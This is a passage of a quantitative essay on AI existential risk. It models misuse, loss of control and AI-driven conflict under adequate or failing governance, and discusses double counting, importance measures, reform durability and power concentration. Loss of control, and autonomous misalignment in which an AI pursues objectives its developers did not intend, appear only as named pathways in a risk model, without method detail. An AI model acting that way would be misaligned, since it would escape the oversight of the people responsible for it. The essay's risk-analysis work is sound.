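Assuming that the pathways are independent within each governance state is convenient but probably wrong. For example, a war could push a government into using military AI that it can't control. If the pathways overlapped as much as possible, the less likely catastrophes would happen only together with the likeliest one, and the risk would be 2% under adequate governance and 10% under failing governance. If they never happened together, the risks would add up to 4% and 19%. The overall risk could therefore be anywhere from 6.8% to 13.0%, and the figure that assumes independence is close to the top of that range.

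### Why governance failure is not a fourth pathway

Governance failure has a 60% chance in this model, far more than any of the pathways. It doesn't belong on the list with them, because it is a condition that usually holds without any catastrophe. The MIT repository and the Delphi panel did list it alongside the dangers it makes worse.

If the analyst avoids that mistake and asks how much of the risk exists because governance may fail, the answer is 8.4 percentage points, as worked out below. Adding these to the 12.33% would count them twice, because the figures for misuse, loss of control and conflict already include them. The total would be 20.7%, which is impossible because the risk would be only 17.92% even if governance were certain to fail. The same check works on similar estimates, because an average over governance states can never exceed the risk in the worst one.

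Lists of risks make it easy to overlook how the risks affect one another. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, objects that qualitative methods don't deal systematically with the dependencies among risk factors. For example, a table that rates misuse "high" and weak regulation "high" has no place to record that one raises the other.

Shares of blame cause similar trouble. The next table removes one thing at a time from the model.

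| What is absent | Remaining risk | Share of the 12.33% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9.35% | 24% |
| Loss of control | 6.08% | 51% |
| AI-driven conflict | 9.89% | 20% |
| Failing governance | 3.95% | 68% |

The shares add up to 163%, and there is no mistake in the arithmetic. Suppose a terrorist causes an epidemic with a model that a working regulator would have kept off the market. Without the terrorist there would have been no epidemic, and without the regulator's failure there would have been none either. Each can take the full blame, in the sense that removing it would have been enough. So if somebody claims that 68% of AI risk is due to bad governance, it doesn't follow that technology accounts for the other 32%. (Removing AI altogether would remove 100%.)

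In about 95% of the cases where a catastrophe happens, only one of the three pathways leads to it. In the other 5%, at least two pathways lead to catastrophe, so removing one would still leave a catastrophe.

### The size of a risk factor

A risk factor has an opposite, which the reference entry *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor: one that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Ord measures a risk factor by taking the risk as things stand and subtracting the risk with the factor at its minimum. For governance failure in the small model, that is

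$$12.33\%-3.95\%=8.38\text{ percentage points},$$

or about two-thirds of the total.

Ord's own example in *The Precipice* is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if everyone knew that the great powers would not fight each other. A tenth of his one-in-six estimate for total risk is roughly 1.7 percentage points. Wiblin and colleagues point out that this makes great-power war a much larger contributor than all the natural risks combined. Adding the 1.7 points to the one in six would be double counting, because in Ord's account great-power war contributes mostly by worsening other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI.

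The minimum for great-power war is obviously no such war, but the minimum for governance failure depends on what the analyst considers feasible. A more ambitious standard would make governance failure a bigger risk factor.

Epidemiologists have a nearly identical measure, the attributable fraction. It is the share of cases of a disease that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to some cause, such as tobacco smoke. If $p$ is the share of people exposed and $R$ is how many times likelier the disease is among them, the fraction is

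$$\frac{p(R-1)}{1+p(R-1)}.$$

With failing governance as the exposure, the probability of exposure $p$ is 0.6, the relative risk $R$ is 17.92/3.95, or about 4.5, and the attributable fraction is 68%, the same as before.

This is smaller than the share of the risk that falls in the failing state, which is 87% (10.75 points out of 12.33), because some of those catastrophes would have happened under adequate governance too. The difference is 2.4 points, the risk that would remain if the failing worlds, 60% of the total, carried a risk of only 3.95%.

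The formula can also mistake correlation for causation. In the medical comparison, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, so the formula would attribute the extra cancers to lighters, though smoking causes them. Some of the risk attributed to governance failure could likewise have another cause. Very fast progress in AI might overwhelm engineers and regulators at the same time, so that the worlds with failing governance are also the ones where AI is hardest to control. If adequate governance in those worlds would reduce the risk only from 17.92% to 9%, the total would fall to 0.4 × 3.95% + 0.6 × 9%, or 6.98%. Governance would then account for 43% of the risk instead of 68%, although every number in the original table is unchanged.

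Engineers use several *importance measures* to answer the same sort of question about the parts of a nuclear plant. Here are those measures for governance, first with the model's chance of governance failure and then with a chance of only 5%.

| Importance measure | How to calculate it | 60% chance of failing | 5% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction worth | Present risk ÷ risk if the part never fails | 3.1 | 1.2 |
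| Risk achievement worth | Risk if the part has certainly failed ÷ present risk | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Birnbaum importance | Risk if it has failed − risk if it works | 14.0 points | 14.0 points |

If governance has a 60% chance of failing, repairing it could reduce the risk a lot, while weakening it further could add comparatively little. With a 5% chance the reverse is true, and the sensible priority would be to stop anyone from weakening it. Somebody who looked only at the risk reduction worth of 1.2 might conclude that governance hardly mattered and cut the regulator's budget. Birnbaum importance is the same in both columns because it leaves out how likely the failure is. Here, every percentage point of probability that moves from failing to adequate governance removes 0.14 percentage points of risk.

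### Why the gains don't add up

A realistic reform might raise the chance of adequate governance from 40% to 50%, but no reform can guarantee it. The table compares such a reform with technical and defensive work that halves one or two of the pathway risks, whether or not governance is adequate.

| Change | Total risk | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.33% | 0 |
| 50% chance of adequate governance | 10.94% | 1.4 |
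| Misuse risk halved | 10.84% | 1.5 |
| Loss-of-control risk halved | 9.20% | 3.1 |
| Governance reform and loss-of-control risk halved | 8.17% | 4.2 |
| Misuse and loss-of-control risks both halved | 7.64% | 4.7 |

Separately, the governance reform removes 1.4 points of risk and the work on loss of control removes 3.1. Together they remove 4.2 points rather than the sum of 4.5, because failing governance is less dangerous once researchers have halved the loss-of-control risk. The gap in risk between the two states of governance shrinks from 14.0 points to 10.4, so the same ten-point reform removes 1.0 point instead of 1.4.

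By contrast, halving misuse and loss of control together removes 4.69 points, slightly more than the 4.62 points from halving each separately and adding the results. Reducing one danger is worth more when a society is likely to survive the others.

This effect is tiny here but can be very large when risks are high. Elga, a philosopher who studied it with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, gives the example of two catastrophes that people have a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Most people would surely choose the second option. In their experiment, participants divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks and on average spread it more evenly than they should have.

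Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. In a simple case, a 10% risk and an independent 90% risk combine to a total risk of 91%. Eliminating the 10% risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, to 90%, while eliminating the 90% risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. Removing the larger risk therefore reduces the total by 81 times as much, although that risk is only nine times as large.

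How much this matters for AI depends on how large one thinks the risks are. A commenter on Elga's post objected that when every risk is 10% or less, the reductions nearly add up, and Elga largely agreed. He calculated that with survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. He says Ord also notes that the effect fades when all the risks are close to zero. None of the pathways in the small model exceeds 10%, so ordinary addition is accurate enough for comparing them, but it would not be for someone who put each of them at 50%.

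Elga and his colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, instead of a list of separate measures. That seems right for governance too, and for a stronger reason than the one in their experiment. A method for making AI safer reduces the risk only if developers use it, and careless developers may not when governance is failing. The table leaves this out, because it is based on the assumption that work on loss of control halves the risk whether or not governance is adequate.

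If the method works only under adequate governance, it lowers the total by 0.4 points instead of 3.1. The method would also make the governance reform more valuable, because adequate governance would bring it into use. Together they would remove 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.8 they remove separately. So better governance and better safety research can either substitute for each other or reinforce each other, depending on how developers behave without adequate governance.

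### Whether the reduction lasts

All these reductions apply to one 20-year period. Thorstad argues that a cut in risk is worth far less over the long run if it lasts only a short time, and his argument applies to governance reforms too.

Suppose the model applies to each 20-year period of a century, and governance is adequate or failing independently in each period. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is then 51.8%. If a reform raises the chance of adequate governance to 50% in the first period and then lapses, this becomes 52.6%. If the reform lasts the full century, it becomes 56.0%, a gain about five times as large. A government could easily confuse the two reforms, since they look identical for the first 20 years.

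Over a thousand years the numbers become rather bleak.

| Governance | Chance of a century without catastrophe | Chance of 1,000 years without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of being adequate in each period | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% chance in each period | 56.0% | 0.3% |
| Adequate in every period | 81.7% | 13% |

Even permanently adequate governance leaves an 87% chance of at least one catastrophe over fifty 20-year periods, because each period carries a 3.95% risk. Governance that seems adequate for one period may therefore be far from adequate for fifty. Ord says in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that if the risk stays at about its present level, the dangerous period can last only "a handful of centuries". *What is existential security* sets out his view that escaping the danger would require the yearly risk to keep falling, or to be extremely low and stay there, though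 it wouldn't have to reach zero.

Thorstad's calculation concerns catastrophes from which there is no recovery, whereas humanity could suffer several global catastrophes in a thousand years and recover. It is also implausible that the dangers of AI will stay the same for fifty periods in a row. For a politician who cares about the next 20 years, the short-lived reform is still worth 1.4 points.

### Risks that come from governing

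Stricter rules in one country can also move the danger to another, which the model has so far ignored. Suppose one country has all the leading developers and makes its governance adequate, which would bring the risk down to 3.95% if they all stayed. If a quarter of AI development moves to a country where governance is failing, and the risk is roughly in proportion to where the work is done, the total is 0.75 × 3.95% + 0.25 × 17.92%, or 7.4%. The better governance then removes 4.9 percentage points of risk instead of 8.4.

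The developers who leave might also be the least careful. If development abroad carried a risk of 25% instead of 17.92%, the law would make the world more dangerous than before once about 40% of the work had moved. The proportional rule is crude, and it could understate the risk of loss of control, since one careless project may be enough to cause it. But advanced AI needs huge data centres and scarce chips, which take time to move.

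Governance can also concentrate power. A licensing regime strict enough to stop dangerous projects might leave two or three approved companies and an agency that knows what they can do and decides whether they may continue. Someone could use that position to take permanent control of a country. Unlike governance failure, this belongs in the list as a fourth pathway, because a permanent dictatorship would itself be a catastrophe. If adequate governance carried a 2% chance of it, the total risk under adequate governance would rise from 3.95% to 5.87%. That chance would have to reach about 14.5% for adequate governance to be as dangerous as failing governance.

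That comparison understates the benefit of regulation if weak governance also lets a company or faction seize power, as it well might. The Delphi panel expected pragmatic mitigations to make power centralisation less likely overall. A government using such a model has to estimate the risk of a power seizure both with and without regulation, and the estimates will depend on details such as whether courts can overrule the licensing agency.

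### An objection to one equation for everything

The strict form of the small model may make its results look more general than they are. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue against collapsing the different pathways into "one universal risk equation". One natural version of such an equation would multiply an AI system's capability by its autonomy, its access to the outside world and other factors. A system with no autonomy would then score zero, even if a person could use it to build a weapon.

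They give each pathway its own function instead. Autonomous misalignment, in which an AI pursues objectives that its developers didn't intend, depends on seven variables, including autonomy and strategic competence. Misuse, organisational failure and competition each depend on four. Only three variables appear in every function: the AI's capability, its access to the outside world, and the weakness of safeguards and governance. The formula for combining the pathways is left as a placeholder, because combining them would require scores on compatible scales and an explicit treatment of overlap and dependence, neither of which is provided.

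The small model avoids part of this objection. It uses probabilities of the same kind of event over the same period, keeps the pathways separate, specifies how they depend on each other and doesn't multiply capability by anything. But the objection does apply to its single switch between adequate and failing governance. Different institutions check orders for custom DNA and inspect AI laboratories, while diplomats try to prevent wars, and a country could do one of these jobs well and another badly.

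The obvious fix is to give each pathway its own governance state. If governance of each pathway has a 60% chance of failing, independently of the others, the total risk is 12.49%. The analyst got the same figure earlier by ignoring governance, and it is correct if the institutions succeed or fail separately. Adequate governance of misuse alone would then lower the total to 10.3%, of conflict alone to 10.9%, and of loss of control alone to 8.0%. The last reduction is more than half of what adequate governance of all three would achieve. A model with one governance state for all three pathways can't show these differences, which would matter to a government with a limited budget.

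Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that don't. People might lose their influence over the future gradually, with no disaster along the way. In symbols, with $E$ for an existential outcome and $C$ for a catastrophe,

$$P(E)=P(C)\,P(E\mid C)+P(E\text{ without }C).$$

Suppose that one catastrophe in ten were permanent, and that there were also a 2% chance of gradual disempowerment. The risk of a permanent catastrophe would be 1.2%, so a model that counted only catastrophes would miss most of the existential risk. Adequate governance would cut the risk of a permanent catastrophe to about 0.4%. Its effect on gradual disempowerment is a separate question, and a regulator who watches for disasters might never consider it.

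### The numbers the model needs

It helps to know which inputs matter before trying to estimate them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude and no more. If the inputs here were equally rough, the results would look like this:

| Change to the inputs | Total risk | Share that adequate governance would remove |
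|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 68% |
| All pathway risks a third as large | 4.3% | 69% |
| All pathway risks three times as large | 33.2% | 65% |
| Only the risks under failing governance a third as large | 5.3% | 26% |
| Chance of failing governance 20% instead of 60% | 6.7% | 41% |

An error that affects the risk estimates equally, whether or not governance fails, greatly changes the total risk but hardly changes the share that better governance would remove. Two people who disagree wildly about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree that better governance would remove about two-thirds of the danger. They would have to agree on how likely governance is to fail and how much worse things are when it does. Most published estimates of AI risk are estimates of the total.

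The model also needs the same definition of the catastrophe for every pathway, but published estimates rarely share one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter reviewing how researchers estimate existential hazards, notes that some studies don't specifically consider severity.

Companies' own definitions don't solve this. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company has since rewritten. That version defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model", such as thousands of deaths. She objects that this leaves out indirect routes, such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely, and cases where several models together do what none could do alone. A risk estimate using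 that definition would omit much of the conflict pathway, even though the danger would remain. She also finds no rigorous justification for the numerical thresholds, and warns that a developer could argue for a higher one to put its system in a lower risk class.

| What the model needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| One event, with a threshold and a deadline | Several definitions that don't match |
| Governance states described by specific actions | Named safeguards against an engineered epidemic; only a sentence in the Delphi study |
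| The chance of each governance state | Forecasts of particular restrictions, but not of a whole governance state |
| The risk of each pathway in each state | The Delphi panel's estimates for 24 overlapping categories, with no separate one for AI-driven war |
| How far the pathways overlap | A warning from Saeri and colleagues that they are probably correlated |
| What adequate governance would achieve in the worlds where it is likeliest to fail | Models with assumed effects, such as Gan's |
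| The risks that governance itself adds | Arguments and examples, without probabilities for a particular policy |
| How long a reform lasts | Individual cases, such as the weak spending on preparedness after Covid |

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to narrow. Researchers could give a panel like Saeri and colleagues' a named package of laws instead of a sentence about pragmatic mitigations, and ask for the chance that governments adopt and enforce it by a given date. They could also ask each expert for the probability of at least one catastrophe with and without the package, which would account for the overlaps without estimating each one. The answers would still be judgements, and experts could still mistake a world that is easy to govern for one that governments have governed well. Researchers could reduce that problem by holding the abilities of AI systems constant across both scenarios,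 as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics. How long a reform would last is harder to judge, because a panel can't observe whether a law passed in 2027 is still working in 2047.
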